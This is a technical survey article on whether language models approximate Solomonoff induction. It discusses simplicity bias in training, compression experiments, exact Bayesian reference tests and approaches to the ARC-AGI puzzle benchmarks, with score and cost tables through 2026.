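Several researchers describe language models too as approximations of Solomonoff induction, although developers train them on human writing rather than the output of random programs. This description combines two claims. The first is that gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce its loss, selects a network much as Solomonoff induction selects programs, with the training text as the data. The second is that a trained model, with its weights fixed, continues the text in its context much as the universal mixture would. *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (Young and Witbrock, 2024) states these as separate hypotheses, and either could hold without the other. Training on the output of random programs can teach a network to imitate the mixture in context, even if gradient descent does not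 select networks in this way. Conversely, training might favour simple functions in a network that sorts photographs and never adapts to anything in its input.

### Does training prefer simple functions?

Many settings of a network's weights fit the same training data but give different predictions on other inputs, so the data alone doesn't determine which setting training reaches. If simple functions take up a larger share of the possible settings, training that starts from random weights is more likely to end at a simple function.

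A single artificial neuron shows how such shares arise. The neuron takes two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero and 0 otherwise. If each of the three parameters can be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 possible settings. Sixteen of these give a constant output (12 always 0, four always 1). The other eleven each give a different function, one of which is "x₁ and x₂". No setting gives any of the remaining three possible functions, which include "exactly one of x₁ and x₂".

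The constant functions take up so many parameter settings because most of the parameters don't affect them. With b at −1, the output is always 0 unless both weights are 1, whereas "x₁ and x₂" needs an exact value for all three parameters. More generally, if fixing k bits of the parameters is enough to produce a function, that function takes up at least 2^-k of all settings. Solomonoff's prior gives a k-bit program the same weight, 2^-k, so the network's architecture acts as the reference machine. Fitting the data then excludes the settings that disagree with it, just as Bayes' rule excludes programs that do.

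The analogy is good, but it leaves much unresolved. Simplicity here is relative to the network. For the neuron, "x₁" and "x₁ and x₂" are equally simple, and "exactly one" is impossible to express. A larger network can express more, but one with a fixed number of layers still cannot run every program. Gradient descent also moves downhill from a starting point rather than drawing at random from the settings that fit, so it could miss a common function or reach a rare one. The argument from shares makes a preference for simplicity plausible, but only experiments on trained networks can show how strong that preference is and what kind of simplicity it favours.

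Young and Witbrock collect evidence on both sides. In favour, they cite a proof that a recurrent network of 1,058 neurons can imitate a universal computer, and the "lottery ticket" hypothesis that a large random network contains small subnetworks which, trained alone, do about as well as the whole. They infer that a random network already contains something close to every program, and that training gives more weight to the relevant ones. That inference goes well beyond the evidence, because the lottery-ticket experiments concern tasks that the whole network can learn, and the proof about recurrent networks depends on numbers of unlimited precision.

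Young and Witbrock also suggest that a network could hold a mixture of programs by averaging the weights of the networks that run each one. This can fail for the neuron. With w₁ = 1 and the other parameters at 0, it outputs x₁, and with w₁ = −1, w₂ = 0 and b = 1, it outputs the opposite. Averaging the two settings gives b = ½ and both weights at 0, so the neuron always outputs 1, whereas a mixture of the two predictions would always give probability one half. Young and Witbrock acknowledge a related difficulty, that one set of neurons cannot keep track of the states of arbitrarily many programs, and leave the proposal for future work.

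Young and Witbrock cite experiments by Delétang and colleagues as evidence against their own hypothesis. In these experiments, transformers generalised well on tasks that need only a fixed number of memory states and worse on tasks that need a stack or a tape. Young and Witbrock therefore offer a weaker alternative, that training reaches simple kinds of computation sooner and a transformer is closer to a mixture of finite-state machines. Under this alternative, a transformer may still implement a mixture, but one that is far from universal.

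### An ideal version of training

Solomonoff induction predicts a single sequence, while a training set is a collection of documents in no particular order. Joining the documents end to end makes their order part of the data, so a predictor given them in alphabetical order would learn that each document comes later in the alphabet than the one before. The ideal learner in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* avoids this by giving every reference machine a weight and, after each document, multiplying that weight by the probability the machine gave the document.

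The paper proves that on a single sequence these learners are exactly the Solomonoff predictors, so the extra layer costs nothing. It also proves that the learner's total excess loss over the whole collection is at most −log2 of the weight it gave the true source at the start. For a weight of 2^-1000 that is 1,000 bits, or a thousandth of a bit per document over a million documents. (A footnote extends the bound to sources without a weight of their own by charging once for describing them on a machine that has one. But that machine would pay for the description again in every document, so the source has to be on the list itself. A list of all machines, which the paper also allows, solves this.)

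After training, the ideal learner is equivalent to a Solomonoff predictor with a different reference machine, one better suited to the documents it has seen. This suggests thinking of a language model as a Solomonoff predictor whose reference machine is chosen by training and whose data is supplied by the context. However, the theorems don't cover gradient descent, and the paper connects them to real models only by analogy. Its one practical observation is that models train better when separate documents in the same training window cannot influence each other's predictions. This is consistent with the theory, but also with the simpler explanation that unrelated text interferes with prediction.

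### A proof that covers every predictor

Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, offer a formal argument for both claims. They build a program that prints a text x and then continues it. The program has four parts: the language model itself, the number of decoding steps, a random seed for the continuation, and x in compressed form, encoded with the model's probabilities. Lower log loss makes the compressed part shorter and so gives the program more weight. Adding up 2^-length over all seeds gives a quantity they call M̄(x), which cannot exceed M(x) because the sum for M(x) includes these programs along with all the others. They conclude that reducing the loss brings M̄ closer to the universal prior, and that the model's next-token predictions therefore approximate Solomonoff's. (A token is a word or piece of a word.)

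The model is the largest part of the program. A billion parameters at two bytes each take up 16 billion bits, which would reduce the program's prior weight to 2^-16,000,000,000. Wan and Mei remove this penalty by building the trained parameters into the reference machine. But the same step would remove the penalty for any computable predictor, which is Sterkenburg's objection again. Each round of training also changes the machine, and therefore the M that training is supposed to approach.

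The argument has a separate gap in going from weights to predictions. A prediction is a ratio of two such weights and, as in an unfinished program search, lower limits on the weights do little to constrain their ratio. Wan and Mei simply write that the ratios for M̄ and M are approximately equal. According to *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, a later version of Wan and Mei's paper explicitly assumes that M̄ and M are close.

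Wan and Mei's own arithmetic rules that assumption out. They allow two wasted bits per token in the compressed text, so M̄(x) shrinks relative to the model's probability for x by a factor of 4 with every token, or about 10^602 over a thousand tokens. But M(x) stays above a fixed fraction of that probability, because the model is one of the computable sources in the mixture. The factor cancels when Wan and Mei rescale the predictions to add up to one, which hides the problem. Standard arithmetic coding would remove it, because it wastes only a couple of bits per text. The remaining result would be that programs which decode text using a given predictor make predictions like that predictor's, which is true of every predictor, good or bad.

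Wan and Mei derived the testable prediction that the most useful examples to put in a prompt are those on which the model is least confident of the right answer. In tests on classifying spam, emotions and news, such examples worked better than high-confidence ones, particularly for smaller models. But almost any learner gains more from an example it would have got wrong, so the result isn't evidence for Solomonoff induction in particular.

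### Compressing images and sound

A general-purpose predictor should do well on unfamiliar data, and file compression measures this directly. In the best-known result, Delétang and colleagues (2023) used models with billions of parameters, trained only on text, to compress a gigabyte of images and a gigabyte of speech, as recounted in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues, 2024). The files were smaller than those made by PNG and FLAC, which are specialised formats for images and sound, but only if the model's size isn't counted. Even a one-billion-parameter model takes up two gigabytes, twice the size of either dataset.

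Whether to count the model's size as part of the compressed size depends on the question. If the question is how short a description of this one gigabyte can be, the model must be counted, because nobody can decompress the file without it. For the claim about context, the model needn't be counted, because it serves as the reference machine and any number of files can share it. If a two-gigabyte model compresses files to 40% of their original size and an ordinary compressor reaches 50%, the extra savings equal the model's size after 20 gigabytes of files.

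Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues always included the model's size in the compressed size, so they had to keep their transformers small, between 0.8 and 40.3 megabytes. They trained each one on 165 gigabytes of raw bytes from text, images or audio, or a mixture of these, and tested it on a gigabyte of each kind from different collections. On audio, the best model reduced the data to 49% of its original size, compared with 54% for FLAC. A transformer by Fabrice Bellard, which starts untrained and learns from the file while compressing it, reached 51%. It has no trained weights to send, but its poor predictions early in the file make the compressed file larger.

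The small transformers beat the standard compressors on every kind of data they had trained on, and a model trained on all three kinds did nearly as well on each as a model trained on that kind alone. On kinds missing from their training, they did not. The range of data they compressed well therefore came from the training mixture. Delétang and colleagues had found the same contrast with small transformers trained only on Wikipedia text, which were far worse at images and audio than the large models they tested. Size seems to matter for transfer, but the large models had also seen much more text, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of size and training data.

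*The KoLMogorov Test* (2025) avoids the accounting problem by asking a language model to write a short program that prints the given data. The recipient then needs only the program and an interpreter. For example, a compressor that looks for repeats finds none in the numbers from 0 to 255 in order, but 18 characters of Python, `print(*range(256))`, print them all. The test measures how often the model's programs are correct and how much they compress the data. The length of each correct program is an upper bound on the data's Kolmogorov complexity. For part of the test, the designers know a short solution because they generated the sequences by combining simpler ones in a small language made for the purpose.

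A failure on this test is harder to interpret than a success, because a model may predict each next number correctly and still write a faulty program. The test mainly measures program search guided by a learned model, while compressing data with the model's probabilities measures prediction.

### Is compression the right evidence?

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors* argues that compression is too easy a test of Solomonoff induction. A dictionary compressor shrinks a repetitive file by replacing repeated strings with references to earlier copies, without searching over programs. If a language model compresses the same files well, this may only show that it detects the same repetition. A stricter test would use sequences that ordinary compressors shrink equally well but whose shortest generating programs differ in length.

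The paper supports this with a small experiment in which 48 hidden rules each generated a binary sequence. Each predictor received 16 digits and had to produce the next 64. Context tree weighting had a log loss of 0.81 when predicting the next digit, compared with 6.89 for a small transformer trained on the same 16 digits. However, both got only about 54% of the continuation right. An average over the listed rules that fitted the data got 75% right with equal weights and 65% with more weight on shorter programs.

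So a lower log loss on the next digit does not necessarily mean that a predictor is better at identifying the rule. The rest of the comparison is weaker evidence, because the list of 11,250 candidate rules included the correct one, which gave the averages a large advantage, and 16 digits are hardly enough to train a transformer. Weighting rules by length also did worse than weighting them equally, which makes Solomonoff's prior harder to defend.

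### Current models against an exact mixture

If the class of programs is small enough, one can compute the mixture and compare a model's predictions with it. Ozelim and Zenil (2026) did this in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*. They ran all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions on a minimal machine that moves along a tape of bits, flips them and repeats loops. Weighting the programs by length gave them the exact posterior for any set of examples. They then tested 105 model configurations, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.

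In one task, the model saw up to eight input-output pairs from a hidden program and had to give the output for a new input. In the other, it saw an output digit by digit and had to give probabilities for whether the next symbol would be 0, 1 or the end of the output. The score is 1 if the model's probabilities match the exact mixture, ½ if they are only as close to it as a uniform guess over the three symbols, and 0 for the worst possible predictor.

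The best models answered up to 92% of questions correctly, but 45 of the 46 models whose probabilities were available scored below ½. GPT-5.6 answered 86% correctly and scored 0.33. Larger models answered more questions correctly but came no closer to the mixture. The exact mixture got every answer right after five examples, while the models averaged 62% after eight. Of the models' wrong answers, 41% were copied from the outputs in the examples.

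The choice of reference machine explains a good part of these low scores. Ozelim and Zenil did not tell the models which machine had generated the data, so a low score may reflect a different prior rather than poor updating. They acknowledge that a thirteen-instruction program is so short that translating between two machines could take as much code as the program itself. They say testing the models with a full description of the machine is a necessary control, but they have not run it.

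The choice of tasks also distorted the scores. In the digit-by-digit task, 89% of the divergence came from the end symbol. The researchers had selected outputs of at least three digits, but the mixture still gave substantial probability to shorter ones. Where it gave the end symbol a probability of at least one half, the output ended only 20% of the time. The models gave an average probability of 24% there, much closer to the actual rate. However, the median model gave a 44% probability to the output ending before the first digit, which was impossible. Ozelim and Zenil suspect that this comes from chat, where a message may end at any point. Even with the end symbol left out, 69 of 80 runs were further from the mixture than a uniform guess was.

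Two of the study's results depend less on the choice of machine. If the examples contain no errors, each new one can only raise the true program's posterior, whatever the prior. A Bayesian predictor can still lose a correct answer if a wrong program happens to lead, but this should be rare and temporary. The exact mixture gained 406 correct answers and lost 46, all of which it later recovered. The models gained 13,702 and lost 6,545, and in 24% of the cases where a run had solved a task at some point, it ended with the wrong answer. This is the best evidence in the study that the models are not updating as Bayesians would, though a sufficiently odd prior could produce some of these losses.

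The other result is weaker. A Bayesian predictor that gives the true program a weight of 2^-10 loses at most 10 bits on its output, and the models lost more than that on 86.7% of the outputs. Those losses are consistent with Bayesian prediction only if the prior gives each of those programs a weight of less than about a thousandth, a condition that is easy to meet. Even a uniform guess loses more than 10 bits on outputs of six digits or more.

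*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors*, which shares both of these authors, reports a different test on 26 versions of open models with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters. If a mixture gave a weight of 0.1 to the simple counting estimator from context tree weighting, its loss would never exceed that estimator's by more than log2 10, or 3.32 bits. On sequences of 24 digits, each 0, 1 or 2, every model exceeded this limit on its worst sequence. The excess loss over the estimator on that sequence was 4.5 bits for the best model, 36.5 for the median and 128 for the worst.

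On its worst sequence, the median model did worse than a predictor that learns nothing. A predictor that always gave each digit a probability of one third would be at most 32.4 bits behind the estimator after 24 digits. The limit of 3.32 bits is arbitrary, though, because the universal mixture might give the estimator a weight of 2^-13 and could then fall 13 bits behind. The important question is whether the deficit stops growing. Over 256 digits, it levelled off at between 7 and 13 bits for three of the models, as it would for a mixture, but kept growing for three others.

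The same study tested whether the models' predictions could be any mixture of 177,591 simple rules, and mostly rejected this. The result is not very informative, because every rule in the class is deterministic, and any predictor that allows for anything else, including Solomonoff induction, must fail the test. The study also did not establish any effect of model size. One family of models seemed to approach the mixture as it grew and another seemed to move away, but putting spaces between the digits removed much of the first trend and completely changed one result in the second. The researchers had also discarded any probability a model gave to anything other than the three digits, which was up to 83%.

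### The objection from log loss, and a reply

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors* argues that the log loss has no term that counts programs or weighs them by length, and that with unlimited data, more computation only brings the network closer to the training distribution. Any resemblance to Solomonoff induction must therefore come from the data, the architecture or the way developers select and weight the text. The paper proposes enumerating programs directly, using methods that Zenil helped to develop, so that extra computation adds new hypotheses.

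This objection to Wan and Mei's conclusion is right, but it doesn't refute either claim about language models. Real training uses finite data, which many networks fit about equally well. The loss doesn't determine which of these networks to choose, and a preference for simple functions would affect that choice.

The best reply to the claim about context starts from the training distribution. Human text is a mixture of many sources, including tables, sums, computer code, verse and the habits of millions of writers. As with the networks trained on random programs, the predictor with the lowest log loss is the Bayesian mixture over those sources, weighted by how often each occurs. When a pattern that makes up one millionth of the text appears in a new context, such a predictor would incur about 20 bits of extra loss in recognising it. Short rules may well occur in text more often than long ones,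 in which case the weights would fall with length even though nobody designed them to.

On this reply, the mixture is not universal, because it covers only the patterns that occur in the text and others that the network happens to treat in the same way. This fits the measurements fairly well, since small transformers compressed only the kinds of data they had trained on, and language models gave poor probabilities for the output of a machine that almost nobody writes programs for. Li and Teng's warning applies here too, because a low average loss can hide large errors on rare patterns, and most patterns in human text are rare.

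None of these tests of probabilities covers systems in which a language model writes a program, runs it and checks the output against the data. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors* explicitly exempts such systems from its conclusions. The check lets them reject a wrong hypothesis outright, whereas a model that only predicts has to detect the error using its weights alone.

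## Finding the rule of a puzzle from a few examples

Researchers often test systems that write and check programs on ARC-AGI, a collection of grid puzzles that AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, and a hidden rule turns the input grid of every pair into the output grid. The solver must then produce the output grid for a new input. Grids have at most 30 by 30 cells, in ten colours. The solver gets two attempts, and an attempt is correct only if every cell is.

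Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old solutions shouldn't help. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), the puzzles assume only basic notions that children acquire by about the age of four, such as objects and simple arithmetic. Two people who tried the hidden puzzles of the original set, now called ARC-AGI-1, solved 97% and 98% of them.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format and more complicated rules. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces a later, interactive version, reports that people need about 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, compared with about 30 for an older one. One reason for the new set was that programs could solve many ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by brute force, trying combinations of simple operations. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) notes that most of those puzzles take only one or two steps of reasoning.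 Both sets have public puzzles, whose answers anyone can look up, and hidden ones for official scores, so scores on the two kinds aren't directly comparable.

### A short program and a long one

In one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, the rule is to colour the black cells inside the smallest rectangle that contains a shape. Here is a miniature version, with # for the shape, a dot for black and o for the new colour.

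```
 demonstration           new grid

 .....      .....        .....
 .#.#.  ->  .#o#.        .#...
 .#.#.      .#o#.        .#.#.
 .###.      .###.        .###.
```

Suppose there are three demonstrations of this size, each with two cells to colour. Every program must also describe the first grids, so we can leave out those bits and count only the ones needed to get from the first grid to the second. One program lists the six cells. In a language with 64 equally likely instructions, the instruction to colour a cell takes six bits, and picking the cell from the 60 in the demonstrations takes about six more, so the list takes about 72 bits. Another program finds the shape, takes the smallest rectangle around it, selects the black cells inside and colours them. These four steps take one instruction each, or 24 bits in total. Solomonoff's prior therefore gives this program 2^48, or about 280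 trillion, times the weight of the list.

With only one demonstration, the list would take about 21 bits, which is shorter than the rule. A rule shortens the description only when it replaces enough data.

The list isn't the rectangle rule's only rival. The row rule, "Colour each black cell that has the shape on both sides of it in its row", also fits the demonstration, but it colours one cell of the new grid where the rectangle rule colours three. If the row rule takes five instructions, or 30 bits, the rectangle rule has 64 times its weight. But in a language without an instruction for rectangles, a program would first have to find the four edges of the shape. If that brings the rectangle rule to eight instructions, the row rule has about 260,000 times its weight. A demonstration with a gap at the shape's corner would distinguish the two rules. Without one, the answer depends on the reference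 machine, and the puzzles rely on people having similar reference machines.

### Compressing a single puzzle

Researchers had already tried to solve these puzzles by looking for short descriptions. *First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (2021) used models built from coloured points and simple shapes, and expected them to cover only a small part of the set. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) replaces such models with a neural network. Its system, CompressARC, starts with a network of 76,000 randomly initialised parameters and trains it only on the puzzle it has to solve.

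The idea starts from a program that prints every grid of the puzzle, including the missing one:

1. Draw a table of random numbers, z, using a stored seed.
2. Feed z to the network, which gives probabilities for the colour of every cell.
3. Draw the colours using a second stored seed, chosen so that all the known grids come out right.

The first seed carries whatever the network needs to be told about this particular puzzle, and the second corrects its remaining errors. Finding the seeds would take exponential time, so CompressARC only estimates how long they would be and minimises the total,

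KL(N(μ, Σ) ‖ N(0, I)) − log p(known grids).

Here z comes from a normal distribution with a learned mean μ and spread Σ. The Kullback–Leibler divergence on the left penalizes moving z's distribution away from pure noise, and the term on the right is the log loss on the known grids. Gradient descent adjusts μ, Σ and the weights together. The missing grid doesn't appear in the formula, so the network's prediction for it follows from a compact description of the others. CompressARC submits roughly the two answers that come up most often during training.

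On the full-size version of the rectangle puzzle, the network had found the answer after 150 training steps. By the end, z held information only about rows, columns and the roles of the two colours. A table describing individual cells lost most of its information between steps 600 and 1,000, but the answer didn't change. Liao and Gu suspect that the network had memorised the cells in its weights, which the formula doesn't count, although it appears to have replaced a list with a rule.

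That omission is large. Even at one bit per parameter, the weights would take 76,000 bits, whereas listing every cell of seven full-size grids takes about 21,000. Liao and Gu call the omission "somewhat reckless". CompressARC therefore doesn't minimise the length of the whole program. The network's symmetry is probably what limits memorisation. The network is designed to treat all demonstrations alike, and to do the same for all colours except black and for all rotations and reflections of the grid. Any distinction between them has to come from z, which does count towards the length being minimised.

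With two guesses per puzzle, CompressARC solves 20% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 34.75% of the easier training puzzles. It takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on a consumer graphics card. A standard image network, also trained on one puzzle at a time, solved 0.75% of the evaluation puzzles, so CompressARC's objective and architecture together matter a lot. The gains from more training soon level off, with the evaluation score rising from 15% after 500 steps to 19.25% after 1,000 and 20% after 2,000. On ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues report a score of 4% for CompressARC.

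CompressARC doesn't learn from other puzzles, but it has a good deal of prior knowledge built in. Liao and Gu designed its layers by hand, guided by the training puzzles. One layer shifts a grid by one cell, and another carries information along rows, columns and diagonals. With layers like these, the system can crop a grid, fill in a pattern and join dots with lines, but it can't count, rotate a shape or repeat an operation many times. As with context trees, people decided which patterns would have short descriptions, and the computer searched within the limits they set.

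### Programs written by a language model

A language model can propose whole programs, and a computer can then test them on the demonstrations. Chollet and colleagues describe several such systems. Eric Pang's system writes rules in Python and builds a library of useful functions as it goes, much as Solomonoff had planned. Jeremy Berman's system writes its rules in English. SOAR, by Julien Pourcel and others, trains the language model further on its own search attempts.

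The company Poetiq built a harness, which is software that calls an existing language model many times and organises the results, and its costs are on record. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, the model writes code for the puzzle, and the harness runs the code, checks the result and sends any errors back to the model to correct. The harness repeats this in several independent runs and combines their answers. In the miniature puzzle, a first draft might colour the whole rectangle and paint over the shape, and running it on a demonstration would immediately expose the mistake.

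The rectangle rule and its rival both pass the check, so the check can't distinguish them. Combining independent runs helps, because a rule that the model writes more often will appear in more of them. If the harness takes a vote, each rule's weight depends on how likely the model is to write it, and not explicitly on program length.

With Google's Gemini 3 Pro as the language model, the harness raised the score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle 38-fold, from $0.81 to $31. Each extra solution therefore cost about $130. Chollet and colleagues verified these figures, and add that the harnesses they have seen are specific to this kind of task.

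In a blind search, 38 times the computation is enough to cover programs just over five bits longer, which is less than one instruction in the 64-instruction language. With the model, the same increase solved many more puzzles, which suggests that the model was already close to the right programs. If a model gives the right program a probability p, it takes about 1/p independent tries to write it, so a few dozen tries find only programs to which the model already gives a fairly high probability. Revision makes the search somewhat more efficient than this, but most of the narrowing-down must have happened before the search began.

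In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger present AlexNot, which uses no neural network. It evolves programs that compress the demonstrations, guided by hand-written pattern detectors. It solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in 30 seconds of processor time each, at a cost of $0.000035. Designers can study the public puzzles while writing such detectors, so the score on hidden puzzles might be lower. Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 ARC Prize competition with 24%, and report 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard. Evidently, each system solves some puzzles that the other doesn't.

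### Weighting the candidates by length

None of these systems uses Solomonoff's weights. Barber, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty*, tried something closer to them on Mini-ARC, a simplified version with grids of 5 by 5 cells. They had GPT-4 write six possible rules for a puzzle in English, or twenty in one test, and gave each rule the score

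simplicity × accuracy.

Accuracy is the share of cells the rule gets right in the demonstrations. Simplicity falls linearly with the rule's length in tokens, from 1 for the shortest rule in the set to 0 for the longest. A weighted vote among the rules, with these scores as the weights, then determines each cell of the new grid.

This scoring differs from Solomonoff induction in how it treats long rules and incorrect ones. If three rules have 20, 30 and 40 tokens, their simplicity scores are 1, 0.5 and 0. With weights of 2^-L and even one bit per token, the second rule would have about a thousandth of the first one's weight and the third about a millionth. The linear score penalises the middle rule much less, but by the published formula it gives the longest rule zero weight, even if that rule is the only correct one. (The reported weights are small but not zero, so the software probably applied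 a minimum.) A rule that contradicts the demonstrations also stays in the vote, with its weight reduced only in proportion to its errors.

Barber and colleagues compared this with Bayesian model averaging, which gave all rules the same prior weight and penalised each wrong cell. The table gives the share of cells each method got right.

| Test | Solomonoff-inspired weights | Bayesian averaging |
|---|---|---|
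| Columns that move alternately up and down, 6 rules | 64% | 48% |
| Moving an object to the centre, 6 rules | 100% | 100% |
| Columns that move alternately up and down, 20 rules | 60% | 64% |

A grid has 25 cells, so the new method was ahead by four cells in one test and behind by one in another. The full benchmark requires every cell to be right, and by that standard each method solved one of the three tests. This is too little evidence to show that either weighting is better. Barber and colleagues emphasise that their method was less overconfident. In the first test, Bayesian averaging often gave its answers a probability near 0.9 although fewer than half were right, while the new method gave some of its answers about 0.65. But a flatter weighting lowers confidence whether or not simplicity is a good guide.

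Barber and colleagues acknowledge that neither weighting could make up for the poor candidates. GPT-4 never wrote the correct rule for the column puzzle, even with twenty attempts. The results also depend on the prompt and on how the software splits text into tokens.

### Answering after long deliberation

The highest scores now come from general reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before answering. Chollet and colleagues regard this chain as a program in English that the model refines as it writes. In excerpts they quote, Claude Opus 4.5 rejects a solution that breaks one of the puzzle's constraints and starts looking for another one. The model both searches for the rule and checks it, without running the rule as code.

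The amount of reasoning varies widely between models. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version built for longer deliberation, used 138,000. Early results were also expensive, with OpenAI's o3 costing more than $200 per puzzle when it reached 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, according to Liao and Gu.

ARC-AGI-2 was at first far harder for these models. Chollet's team reported a score of 3.0% for o3 in May 2025. By the end of that year, Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark. In July 2026, ARC Prize's page *GPT-5.6 Series* listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 92.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% the same month, and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September 2026, OpenAI itself reported 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2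 for GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize warns that self-reported scores often differ from verified ones in the choice of puzzles and prompts, so OpenAI's figure isn't strictly comparable with the others.

The costs on record for ARC-AGI-2 are mostly from 2025, when the scores were still spread out.

| System | Prior knowledge | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | Layers designed by hand | 4% | About 20 minutes on one graphics card (on ARC-AGI-1) |
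| AlexNot | Hand-written pattern detectors | 13.33%, public puzzles | $0.000035 |
| NVARC | A trained network and many synthetic puzzles | 24%, private puzzles | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | General pretraining | 31% | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | General pretraining | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | General pretraining and a harness for these puzzles | 54% | $31 |

### Computation or knowledge?

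More computation per puzzle helps a given model, but only up to a point. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots the same models at several levels of reasoning and notes that their scores typically level off as thinking time grows. CompressARC's scores also levelled off.

The rise from 54% to over 90% doesn't seem to have come from spending more on each puzzle. *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a newsletter article by Alberto, calls that model's cost per puzzle negligible. If the cost fell while the score rose, the improvement must have come mainly from the trained models or from cheaper ways of running them. Training also takes a vast amount of computation, but the model applies what it learned to every puzzle.

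Small networks show the value of such knowledge more directly. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer from scratch on all the public training and evaluation puzzles together, with the test answers hidden. After an hour and a half of training, it solved 44% of the public evaluation puzzles. CompressARC, which treats each puzzle in isolation, took 138 hours to solve 20% of them, though on a slower graphics card. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) claims about 76% for a network of 75 million parameters, also trained only on ARC data, in a little over four hours on a single, more powerful processor. The architectures differ, so learning from other puzzles doesn't explain the whole gap, but it evidently achieved more than CompressARC did in 138 hours of compressing puzzles separately. On ARC-AGI-2, Vakde's network solves only 7% and Cognizant's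 about 17%, so what they learned transfers poorly to longer rules.

It is hard to tell whether the large models' knowledge is a general skill at finding rules or familiarity with this kind of puzzle. The models receive the puzzles as tables of digits. Yet in its reasoning on one puzzle, Gemini 3 Deep Think called 3 green and 6 magenta, which is the benchmark's colour code, although the prompt didn't mention ARC or colours. Chollet and colleagues take this as strong evidence that its training data contained many ARC puzzles. Even if the hidden puzzles stayed hidden, they resemble the public ones, so a model can become good at the type without having seen the answers. Chollet and colleagues say they can't measure how much this raises the scores, or tell whether it is deliberate.

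A developer could train two models that are identical except that one sees no ARC-like puzzles in training, then test both on the hidden puzzles at several levels of reasoning. The difference between the two models' scores would measure the effect of familiarity with such puzzles, and the change in each model's score across those levels would measure the effect of more reasoning.

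## Learning an environment whose goal is not stated

In a static grid puzzle, the designer chooses the demonstrations and the solver knows what to produce. Someone who opens an unfamiliar game without instructions has to experiment to find out what her actions do and work out what counts as winning.

### Games without instructions

The turn-based games of *ARC-AGI-3* test whether a system can learn an environment whose goal is not stated. Each game has at least six levels, played on a 64 by 64 grid with cells in 16 colours. A player has up to seven actions: five keys, an undo and a click on any cell. Players are not told what the keys do or what ends a level. A language model is told only that it is playing a game and should win. Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are semi-private and used for official scores, and 55 are fully private and reserved for a competition.

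The designers avoid letters, numbers and familiar pictures, and they want each game to differ from the others. They consider two games too similar if a single program can solve both and is at most half as long as the two separate solutions combined. For example, two games with 200-line solutions would be too similar if one 200-line program could solve both. This test roughly measures how much information the solutions share.

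In LS20, a public game, the player must carry a coloured symbol to a goal. The level ends only if the symbol matches the goal in shape and colour, which a new player might guess from the resemblance between them. Touching one kind of marker rotates the symbol, and touching another changes its colour. The player has limited energy, which yellow stations refill, but each station works only once, and a player who assumes otherwise may end up stranded. On the fifth level, the marker that rotates the symbol also moves, so the player has to meet it at the right moment. Random play wins the first level about once in 355 attempts. The designers' usual limit is once in 10,000, but they accept lucky wins on opening levels, which serve as tutorials.

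### Scoring against people

ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each game, and kept only those games that at least two of them completed at first sight. For each level, the human baseline h is the number of actions taken by the upper-median player among those who finished, for example the third best of five. A system that takes a actions scores

(h/a)², up to a limit of 1.15.

The published formula applies the limit before squaring, which would allow a maximum of 132%, but the text gives the maximum as 115%. Because of the squaring, a system that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25%. ARC Prize stops a run at five times the baseline. Only actions in the game count, not the reasoning between them, so the score measures how much experience a system needs rather than how much computation.

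Each level is weighted by its number, so level 3 counts three times as much as level 1. The score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. A middling score can therefore come from using too many actions or from leaving levels unfinished. In a game of six levels, a system that finishes them all with twice the human number of actions gets 25%, while one that matches people on the first three and never finishes the fourth gets 29%.

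### From half a percent to two-thirds

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to the April revision of the paper. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists ARC Prize's scores on the semi-private games alongside each model's training data cutoff. The table shows some of these scores, all for models that had only a minimal interface to the game.

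| Model | Release | Training data up to | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | January 2026 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | February 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | May 2026 | 30.2% |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | February 2026 | 2.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | April 2026 | 62.7% |

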